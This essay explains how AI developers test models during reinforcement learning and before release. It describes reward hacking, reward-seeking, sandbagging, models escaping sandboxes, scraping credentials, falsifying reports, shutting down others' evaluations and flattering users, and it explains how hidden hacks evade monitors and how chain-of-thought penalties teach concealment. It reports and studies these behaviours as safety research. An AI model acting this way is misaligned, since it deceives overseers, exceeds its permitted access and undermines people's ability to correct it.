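Before engineers act on a gap, they have to compare it with the forecast's usual error. If forecasts for a benchmark typically miss by 2 points and the measured score has a standard error of 1 point, the combined uncertainty is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 points. The 2.5-point shortfall in the invented run is then unremarkable, even though it could mean the developer has lost 20 days of training. Engineers would learn more from the task loss, which is 8% above its forecast, and from whether other benchmarks also fall short.

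If a model scores below the forecast on many benchmarks, the training program, data or settings may be at fault. The easiest thing to check first is the test itself, including its prompt format and answer extraction. If the loss is on target and only the written answers are poor, the problem is more likely to be in the test. If the loss is high too, engineers can train small models with and without each new component to look for the cause, as Hugging Face did for SmolLM3. The forecast may also be wrong, especially if the engineers tuned the small models badly, and restarting a healthy run would waste a lot of compute.

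Scores far above the forecast deserve the same suspicion. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, which would raise the benchmark score but not scores on new questions of the same kind. If the gain also appears on new questions, the model is more capable than the developer planned for, and the safety tests chosen in advance may be too easy or may omit something the model can now do. The developer can then run tests for dangerous abilities earlier and restrict staff access to the model until they are complete. Anthropic, for instance, ran extra tests after seeing early scores from Claude Mythos Preview.

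Pachocki proposes a fixed trigger that doesn't depend on a forecast for each run. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to have agreed on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them. He also proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

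A shared limit would need to measure loss in the same unit for every model. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If a passage has a total loss of 100, splitting it into 125 tokens gives a log-perplexity of 0.80, well above Pachocki's range. Splitting it into 150 tokens gives 0.67, which is below the range, although the model predicts the text no better. Dividing by the number of bytes instead would remove this difference. Kaplan also notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A model can therefore stay on its forecast throughout pretraining and still gain unexpected abilities afterwards.

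## Testing behaviour during reinforcement learning

The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning to the loss that engineers watch during pretraining is the reward, which is the grader's score. The grader may be a set of unit tests, an answer key or another language model, and it only approximates what the developer wants. A model can therefore raise its reward by getting better at the task or just by getting better at satisfying the grader.

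### Why a rising reward is weak evidence

Reward hacking means earning a high score from the grader without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to repair a program might hard-code the expected test outputs and leave the fault in place. Suppose a model early in a run solves 40 of 100 tasks properly and hacks the grader on 5 more, for a reward of 45%. Later it solves 42 properly and hacks 28, for a reward of 70%. Only 2 of the 25 percentage points gained come from solving more tasks properly.

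Training can strengthen a hack even if the model rarely tries it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and the training program compares each reward with the group's average. If 16 attempts at a difficult task include 15 failures with a reward of 0 and one successful hack with a reward of 1, the average is 1/16. The hack scores 15/16 above the average and each failure 1/16 below it, so the program adjusts the weights to make the hack more likely. If the task is impossible, only hacks can earn a reward.

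A model may also learn a more general habit than any single trick, in which it forms an idea of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In one example, a user asked a partly trained OpenAI model for an odd number, but the model gave an even one because stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

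On tasks where the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that cares about the developer's intentions. Testers therefore can't distinguish the two from the reward or the model's behaviour on those tasks.

### Checking the tasks and the scores

Developers can look for hackable tasks before training begins. Anthropic checked the training environments (the tasks together with their tools and graders) for Claude Mythos Preview, looking for possible reward hacks and for instructions that didn't match what the grader rewarded. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company found and fixed many faults but still trained on some faulty environments, and it has not measured how well the check works. It separately checked for environments where gaining power or resources would help the model earn a reward, and found nothing concerning.

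During the run, engineers test checkpoints on held-out tasks with different graders. If the reward rises by 25 points but the held-out score rises by only 2, the model has probably improved more at scoring well with its usual grader than at doing the tasks.

A model can cheat on held-out tests too. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 20 and fails the rest. Its score is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the evaluator drops those 20 tasks. Engineers therefore need to track the rate of cheating separately. Tasks with no legitimate solution help them do this, because a model can only pass them by cheating.

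### Reviewing training transcripts

Each attempt leaves a transcript of what the model wrote and did, usually including its chain of thought. Models often write that they intend to cheat, so the chain of thought can reveal a hack that the grader missed. A run produces too many transcripts for people to read, so developers use an automated monitor to flag the suspicious ones.

Serious misconduct is usually rare, which makes false alarms a problem. Suppose 1,000 out of a million transcripts contain serious misconduct. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest produces 900 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. If a second, more careful monitor keeps 90% of the correct alarms and only 1% of the false ones, 810 correct and about 50 false alarms remain, few enough that a team of people could check them. However, the second monitor cannot recover the 100 cases that the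 first one missed.

After its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them from reinforcement learning, for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four, because Anthropic had overlooked some tests that had internet access.

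Engineers can also use transcripts to see whether a behaviour becomes more common during a run. Anthropic looked for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task. It found examples during reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise, which suggests the training tasks did not directly reward the behaviour. For a comparison like this, engineers have to apply the same monitor to the whole run and allow for changes in the mix of tasks.

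A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as help it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic later tried new monitors on the transcripts. They would have caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the attack as simulated.

### An automated audit, step by step

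Training transcripts cover only the situations that arise in training. In an automated behavioural audit, one model plays out new scenarios with the model under test, and another model scores its conduct. Anthropic released an open-source tool for such audits, Petri, in October 2025. With Petri, an audit of a checkpoint might go like this:

1. An engineer describes a scenario in a few sentences: "The target keeps the books for a clothing shop. It discovers that it paid an invoice twice last week. See whether it tells the manager."
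2. The auditor model works out the details. It writes the target's instructions, invents a manager and an accounts program, and sends the first message, in which the manager asks for a summary of the month.
3. The target model, which is the checkpoint under test, replies or asks to use the accounts program. No such program exists, so the auditor makes up its output, including the two identical payments.
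4. The auditor continues the conversation and adapts to the replies. If the target admits the mistake at once, the auditor can return to an earlier point and add pressure, for instance by having the manager mention a bonus for a month without errors.
5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores several aspects of the target's conduct from 1 to 10. For deception, an open admission might score 1 and a summary that conceals the second payment 8.
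6. A program combines the scores from many scenarios, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

The first version of Petri came with 111 scenarios and a judge that scored 36 aspects of conduct. An engineer who runs each scenario five times gets 555 transcripts. If the model being tested deceives someone in 11 of them at one checkpoint and in 22 at the next, the difference is 1.9 standard errors, so chance could explain the doubling. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because the five transcripts from one scenario tend to be similar. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 conversations, there is a 57% chance that none of the 555 transcripts will show it. A review of millions of training transcripts is much more likely to find such rare behaviour.

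Two checkpoints also never have quite the same conversation, because the auditor adapts to each of them. Engineers can limit these differences by keeping the auditor and the judge unchanged, and by having both checkpoints continue from the same point in an old transcript. Anthropic used a similar method to investigate its incidents, rerunning models from chosen moments with different evidence about whether their surroundings were real. It found that Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

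An audit can test only the scenarios that somebody has thought of. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct as severe as that in its incidents. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such tests, and in one of them Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a similar experience at OpenAI, where staff using a model trained for long tasks saw failures that no existing test had captured. The company therefore paused access to the model and built new tests from those failures.

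### The training run behind OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally broke into outside systems, including some belonging to Hugging Face. An unreleased research model carried out most of this activity. OpenAI then used improved monitors to review millions of past attempts from training and testing to find where the behaviour came from.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that out-of-bounds probing had become more frequent in one training run that contributed to the research model. The model searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected system settings and tested the limits of its tools. In one task, it had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a high reward, so training reinforced this behaviour.

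In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents, meaning separate copies of the model working on different tasks, stayed roughly constant. The rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. When serious cases are a small share of the total, they can increase tenfold without noticeably changing the overall rate, so engineers need to chart each level of severity separately. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training in which agents are supposed to cooperate through an official tool.

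OpenAI examined this run because the resulting model had misbehaved, and it had the benefit of hindsight when monitoring the run. The results therefore don't establish how often such trends occur in other runs, or how many of them lead to an incident. The rewarded examples make it plausible that training encouraged the later behaviour, and OpenAI says only that training may have contributed.

The tests themselves made the problem worse. The cybersecurity test where the incident occurred had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

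OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand their significance. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to a test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The company was already monitoring many of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, but not the tests in which the incident happened.

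### Rules for stepping in

OpenAI responded by extending alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, to a model's whole lifecycle. The tests now also cover models that OpenAI never releases but uses internally or to train other models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the July incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

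OpenAI is introducing severity thresholds that determine how it responds to problems found during reinforcement learning: contain the problem immediately, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next run. Under such a scheme, engineers might repair a grader after a minor reward hack but halt the run if the model tries to leave its sandbox. By setting thresholds in advance, the developer commits to a response before knowing how inconvenient it will be.

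OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that triggers these responses. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass possible problems to more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the model, though the figure varies widely between tasks.

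OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On the invented cluster of 16,000 chips, each half-hour pause would cost $16,000. One unnecessary pause a day for 90 days would cost $1.4 million, only about 2% of the price of the invented run.

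OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. But it improved the monitors partly by studying this incident, so they may be worse at detecting new kinds of misconduct.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold while staff tested smaller ones. OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the earlier example of an impossible task with 16 attempts, such graders would also reward an honest report that the task cannot be done, so a hack would no longer be the only behaviour to reinforce.

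### How reward-seeking grows across checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking at four checkpoints from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. All four came from a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that stated as fact what the grader rewarded. They chose this method because a model that was simply told what the grader rewarded might treat the claim as false or detect that it was being tested.

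Each measurement requires two copies. The first learns that the grader rewards some feature f of computer code while users prefer its opposite, and the second learns the reverse. Both copies then write code for the same tasks, and the researchers compute

grader gap = rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second copy

If the first copy uses f in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to give the grader and the users conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might otherwise act as if users wanted the same thing.

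The researchers chose three style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. These make six pairs, so each checkpoint needed 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 trained copies. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap rose between the early and late checkpoints for all three pairs that included the grader, and changed comparatively little for the other three. If the only difference were that later checkpoints had learned the documents better, the gaps in the other pairs should have grown too.

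The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish the task. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing the task, % | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty, % |
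|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. A developer who tested only the late copy that broke 9% of its promises might have concluded that the model was fairly honest.

The researchers checked the method on models with known habits. Training by another group to make the open model gpt-oss-120b hack its rewards raised its average gap on one feature from 33 to 86 points. The same kind of training raised Kimi K2.5's gap only from 2 to 15 points. The method also identified the preferences of models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership. It was less successful with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to the model's incomplete training.

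The evidence from o3 is also limited because it comes from one training run and mostly from coding tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was small or uncertain, and the researchers do not know why. As a side effect, both versions of the documents made the model break fewer promises than before at the early checkpoint, probably because both drew attention to honesty.

Developers could afford to repeat the measurement during a run. Each copy trains on about 20 million tokens, so training 36 copies of the invented model with 200 billion weights would cost about $1,200. Most of the measurement's cost would come from having the copies write roughly 150,000 answers for each checkpoint.

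Schoen and Nitishinskaya took a simpler approach in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They counted how often certain kinds of reasoning appeared in the chains of thought of o3 checkpoints. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over a part of the training that included no alignment tasks. On capability tests the share stayed at zero, but broader reasoning about graders, rewards and oversight increased on both kinds of test. On many of the alignment tests, the rate of misconduct rose or stayed about the same.

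On the test with falsified reports, reasoning about graders became steadily more common while answer length barely changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. The model also began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. The researchers found these terms only by reading many transcripts, so a simple keyword search would have undercounted the behaviour.

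Later training had uneven effects. Between the last of these checkpoints and the released o3, reasoning about graders and oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task. On a test where a high score would block the model's release, this reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the test with falsified reports, the reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Despite this apparent improvement, the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had stopped writing about the grader.

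### When training against a monitor teaches concealment

A developer with a good monitor may want to make it part of the grader, so that the model loses its reward whenever the monitor catches a hack. Suppose that an honest attempt at a task succeeds 30% of the time. An obvious hack always satisfies the grader, but the monitor catches it 90% of the time. A well-hidden hack also satisfies the grader, and the monitor catches it only 20% of the time. The average rewards are

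honest attempt: 0.3
obvious hack: 1 − 0.9 = 0.1
hidden hack: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

If the model never tries a hidden hack, the penalty works and training favours honest attempts. Once the model does try one, training favours it over both honest attempts and visible hacks, and the monitor flags fewer attempts even as hacking becomes more common. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed this in 2025. When they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out of its chain of thought and often kept cheating.

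The safest response is to repair the task. If the grader no longer accepts the hack, both the obvious and hidden versions of it earn no reward, and the honest attempt has the highest average reward. But developers cannot find every fault in advance, as Anthropic's check of its environments showed. As a backup, Anthropic uses inoculation prompting, which explicitly permits the hack in the training instructions. The model may still learn to hack, but it is less likely to learn that breaking rules is acceptable in general.

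Developers can also use a monitor only to raise alarms and keep its verdicts out of the reward. This removes the direct pressure on the model to hide, but indirect pressure can remain. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that if engineers add examples of more pleasant reasoning to the training data each time they see alarming reasoning, after enough rounds this becomes hard to distinguish from training directly against the chain of thought. It proposes that developers record what they saw at each point and how they changed the training in response, so a reviewer can judge how much pressure has built up.

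Developers can partly check what a model writes by measuring its internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite a result from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in which such a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training attempts, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that a model could learn to evade these monitors too if developers trained against them. Models still write reasoning openly, and the pair are using it to find out which other detection methods work.

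Testing earlier checkpoints may uncover evidence that testing the final model would miss. Apollo Research argues that a model with harmful goals can escape detection only if it judges well when to act on them and its reasoning is unreadable. An intermediate checkpoint may not yet have both properties, so testing it gives the developer a better chance of detecting the goals. How often this would help is uncertain, since a model could acquire both properties before any test detected its goals. Evaluators can test intermediate checkpoints while training continues, so this need not delay a release.

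Low rates of misconduct in a nearly finished model can be hard to interpret without results from earlier in training. Apollo Research found that a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra remarked that it might be under test, and Apollo had only three days for testing. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan, announced in November 2026, for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside OpenAI. Their work will include examining whether training itself encourages models to subvert oversight.

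## Running a prepared test suite at the end of training

The last round of tests starts when the developer has a checkpoint it wants to use. Staff and customers are waiting for the model by then, and every extra day of testing delays it. Developers therefore do as much of the work as they can during training.

### What can be ready before the model exists

Most of a test suite doesn't depend on the model, so it can be prepared before training ends. Engineers can write the tasks, build the sandboxes and check the graders against answers that people have already marked. They can also reserve chips for the new model and for the models that will audit and judge it. Managers can name the people who will read suspicious transcripts and the person who will make the decision. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decides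 what the results mean for the company's risk assessment, according to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report Anthropic published alongside that model.

A developer can also set pass marks in advance. It might decide to hold back any model that takes a severely harmful action in more than 2 of 3,000 audit sessions. A bad result is harder to explain away if the developer chose the number before anyone saw the score. In practice, developers leave a lot to judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 does not cross its higher threshold for biological weapons, but wants to know what score would have crossed it.

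Some preparation has to wait until the model is available. Before then, engineers can't be sure how it will format its answers, how long it will work on a task, which harness will suit it best or whether their tasks are hard enough. According to the system card that Anthropic published in June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR would have needed to develop harder tasks, which is slow work to begin after training has ended.

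### From dry run to decision

Engineers start before training ends, with a dry run of the whole suite on an earlier checkpoint. The scores matter little, because the purpose is to find faults such as a tool with an expired password, a grader that rejects a new answer format, or a sandbox that fills its disk after ten hours. Engineers can save compute by running only a sample of the tasks, but they have to run each one to its full length, or they will miss faults that take hours to appear.

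A dry run can also check that the tests are safe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models attacked real systems from test environments that were supposed to have no internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the environments to the internet. An engineer could have found the fault by trying to reach an outside address from inside each sandbox.

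Faults that distort scores without crashing anything are harder to find. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to speed up a program that trains a language model, and its score is how many times faster the program becomes. Anthropic discovered that the test had been running on a mixture of processor types, so the score depended partly on which machine each attempt got. In June 2026, after it had already published the old scores, Anthropic reran the test on identical processors. Claude Mythos Preview's score rose from 42 to 61 and Claude Opus 4.7's from 35 to 51, while Claude Opus 4.5's barely changed. Repeated runs of one checkpoint on different machines could have revealed this fault, but a single dry run probably would not have.

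Next, the developer chooses a release candidate, usually by running a short test suite on several late checkpoints. Anthropic tests multiple snapshots and bases its decision on the release candidates' results and on trends during training. For updates to ChatGPT, OpenAI often tests many small changes separately, combines them into one model and then tests the combination. Once engineers have chosen a candidate, they can record a digital fingerprint of its weights so that anyone can later check that the developer released the model it tested.

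The main tests then run at the same time on separate machines. Programs score most of the results, and monitors flag transcripts that people should read. For example, if the agent tests produce 16,000 transcripts and a monitor flags 3% of them, ten people who split these 480 transcripts and spend 15 minutes on each would need 12 hours. The decision-maker then reviews the scores and the readers' findings, and can approve the model, restrict who may use it, send it back for more training or withhold it.

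### A worked schedule

The following invented schedule has five tracks, all of which start when training ends.

| Track | Running, hours | Reading, hours | Total, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks of general ability | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Replay of old staff requests | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Automated behavioural audit | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Attacks by security staff | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Agent tasks | 18 | 12 | 30 |

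The tracks would take 86 hours if run one after another, but running them in parallel takes 30, the length of the longest track. Making the audit faster would not speed up the decision, which has to wait for the agent tasks. Extra machines may not help either if a single task takes 18 hours.

The readers could finish sooner by starting on completed tasks at hour 8. They would then do 10 of their 12 hours of reading before the last task ends. The agent tasks would take 20 hours in total, and the developer would have to wait for the attacks by security staff, which take 22 hours, before deciding.

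Suppose that at hour 16 of the original schedule, engineers discover a fault in the harness that invalidates every agent task run so far. Even if they repair it at once, they have to restart the 30-hour chain, and the results arrive at hour 46. A developer that had promised a decision within 36 hours would be tempted to shorten the tasks or skip some of the reading. If the engineers had found the fault in a dry run two weeks earlier, they could have repaired it during training without delaying the results.

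Even after a dry run, the final model may cause delays by working on tasks for much longer than the earlier checkpoint did, or by triggering a fault that the earlier one didn't. It is sensible to leave some spare time, perhaps enough to repeat the longest track once.

### The 24-hour window for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published an account of one short final test. Before Claude Mythos Preview, the company let staff use a new model snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff could then use it in tools such as Claude Code, where the model writes programs and runs commands on a computer, sometimes with little supervision.

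Results during the training of Mythos Preview pointed to a large jump in ability. Anthropic worried that a misaligned model might damage the company's systems from the inside, so in February 2026 it introduced a new step. For 24 hours, it kept the first usable version out of these tools and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment, security and the study of models' internal workings ran about a dozen tracks in parallel, including:

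- a larger automated behavioural audit than usual, plus a version in which researchers suppressed the model's evaluation awareness by altering its internal activity
- tests of the model's ability to evade safeguards
- checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities
- measurements of how much the model could work out without writing down any reasoning
- a replay of a week of real requests from staff coding tools, with a monitor checking the model's responses
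- a review of its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own weights or Anthropic's most important cryptographic keys

The team combined the results into a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before they lifted the restriction.

The team found no evidence that the model was pursuing consistent goals of its own and recommended internal use. The model refused when pressured to steal weights or keys, and in one test it told the user about the malicious instructions it had received. But it was clearly better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. It could also reason more without writing anything down, which makes hidden planning more plausible. It sometimes misrepresented its work, for instance by claiming steps it had not carried out or knowingly submitting a wrong proof.

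The model became available to staff on 24 February. Over the following weeks, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation that no longer produced useful results, and it shut down every user's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. In another, it published internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. It also searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials, and in several cases gained access to resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

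The most serious example came from a behavioural test in which a simulated user asked the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model found a way to reach the wider internet and sent the message. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

Anthropic acknowledges that the 24-hour window caught none of the most concerning behaviours. Its regular audits during training had not shown clearly how severe those behaviours were. A review of training transcripts found that the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of task attempts and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic had seen some reward hacking of this general kind before it released the model to staff, but could not tell how it would carry over to real work.

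### Why the window missed the worst behaviour

In its later review, Anthropic gave several reasons. The auditor model has difficulty simulating the very long sessions in which the problems occurred, and the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need many transcripts to see them. A small test group uses the model in fewer ways than the whole company does, but a larger group would have defeated the purpose of restricting access. The short deadline also encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures.

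A rough calculation shows how much the first of these problems limits a one-day test. If a behaviour occurs in one session out of 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it. To finish in a day, the developer would have to run 6,250 sessions at a time if each lasted half an hour, or 150,000 if each lasted 12 hours. Testers need fewer sessions if they choose situations that make the behaviour more likely, but they first have to suspect what it is.

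On tests of what a model is inclined to do, every version of Mythos Preview looked safer than the older Claude Opus 4.6. But a test that only counts reckless actions can show an improvement even when the expected damage rises. If a new model takes reckless actions half as often as the old one, but each does ten times as much damage because the model is more capable and has more access, the expected damage is five times as high.

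Anthropic planned to rehearse its tests and attacks on an even earlier snapshot so it could fix any problems with them in advance. It also planned more tests inside the tools staff use. Anthropic still considered the window worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models.

That seems a reasonable judgement for a check on the most acute dangers, such as a model that would steal its own weights when asked. But the case gives little evidence about how much the window reduced the risk, since the team approved the model and the serious incidents happened afterwards. Monitoring of staff use revealed them. Anthropic changed the training in response, and all the severe incidents involved versions that predated some of its most effective changes.

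### How later models were tested

In June 2026, Anthropic made the audits more realistic for Claude Mythos 5. It ran about 2,900 audit sessions, using roughly 1,450 scenarios and two auditor models. In some sessions, the model could use real tools on an isolated computer, including Claude Code with copies of Anthropic's programs. The auditor could also continue from real staff sessions in which models had behaved recklessly. Another 86 scenarios began with real sessions that offered especially good opportunities to undermine Anthropic or its safety work.

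These changes address the problem of faking long sessions, because the model can continue a real one. They help less with rare behaviour, which 2,900 sessions can easily miss. Monitoring of staff use again found behaviour that nobody had planned to test for. Several copies of Mythos 5 that were solving mathematics problems had accidentally been placed in the same workspace. They shut down each other's programs and disguised their own to protect them. Anthropic concluded that the reports from early users did not contradict its test results in any important way.

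Neither the May system card for Claude Opus 4.8 nor the June system card has a separate section on a 24-hour window. Anthropic still had a review process of this kind in August, when its *Risk Report* (2026) included a section on the "pre-internal-deployment review process".

The same report covers a model that Anthropic calls Model 2 and intends only for internal use, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*. This review matters more than usual for such a model because there is no later public release at which the developer would have to test it again. Mowshowitz considers early internal use valuable evidence if the developer monitors it properly, but doubts that Anthropic would notice every problem, given how long its tests had unintended internet access.

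In September, Anthropic again reported rare problems it had found by monitoring internal use, this time with Claude Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz's commentary on the November system card for Mythos 5.2 follows the card's own sections. Its headings include behaviour during early use, the automated audit and sandbox escapes, but none is about a fixed-length test window.

A 24-hour limit would be harder to justify for the newest models. In tests before its release, Mythos 5.2 took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). To see how a model behaves towards the end of such a task, a developer has to wait more than a day or start from a saved session that is already well advanced.

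### Testing one checkpoint and releasing another

Developers often keep improving a model while others test it. OpenAI did this with o1, the reasoning model it released in December 2024. According to *Scope of testing*, a passage in o1's system card, outside experts attacked a near-final checkpoint, and OpenAI ran its preparedness evaluations on the same checkpoint. These evaluations test for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI ran its standard safety tests, multilingual tests and chain-of-thought checks on the released version.

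Between the two, OpenAI had trained the model to follow instructions and required formats more closely. It judged these changes small and decided the earlier results still applied. This may well have been right for questions of knowledge, because the pretrained model underneath was the same, but it is less obvious for agent tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model must format a command correctly at each one. If it formats each command correctly 95% of the time, it gets through all 20 steps in 36% of attempts. At 99%, it gets through in 82%. A modest improvement in formatting could therefore more than double the score on a test of dangerous abilities.

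The gap between testing and release can also be long. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model on 9 November, using a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR followed these early observations with a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic in October, using much more internal information.

A later version can also be safer than the one that testers saw, as with Mythos Preview, but a developer can't assume this without testing it. The practical way to check is to repeat the automated part of the suite on the released checkpoint, compare the results with the tested checkpoint's question by question, and ask the human testers to return only if the differences are larger than noise would explain. This requires freezing the model long enough to finish the comparison.

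A new system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, can also alter its behaviour within minutes without changing the weights. A fingerprint of the weights would not reveal such a change, so engineers need to record the prompt and other settings alongside the fingerprint.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

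OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests that the update had passed. Automated suites measured mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests mainly checked whether malicious users could get harmful help. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

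Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related subjects. The company gave more weight to the positive numbers than to the staff's vague unease and released the model.

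OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The cause was probably a combination of changes. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on the same ratings. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and the flattery will raise the model's score on a test that uses those ratings.

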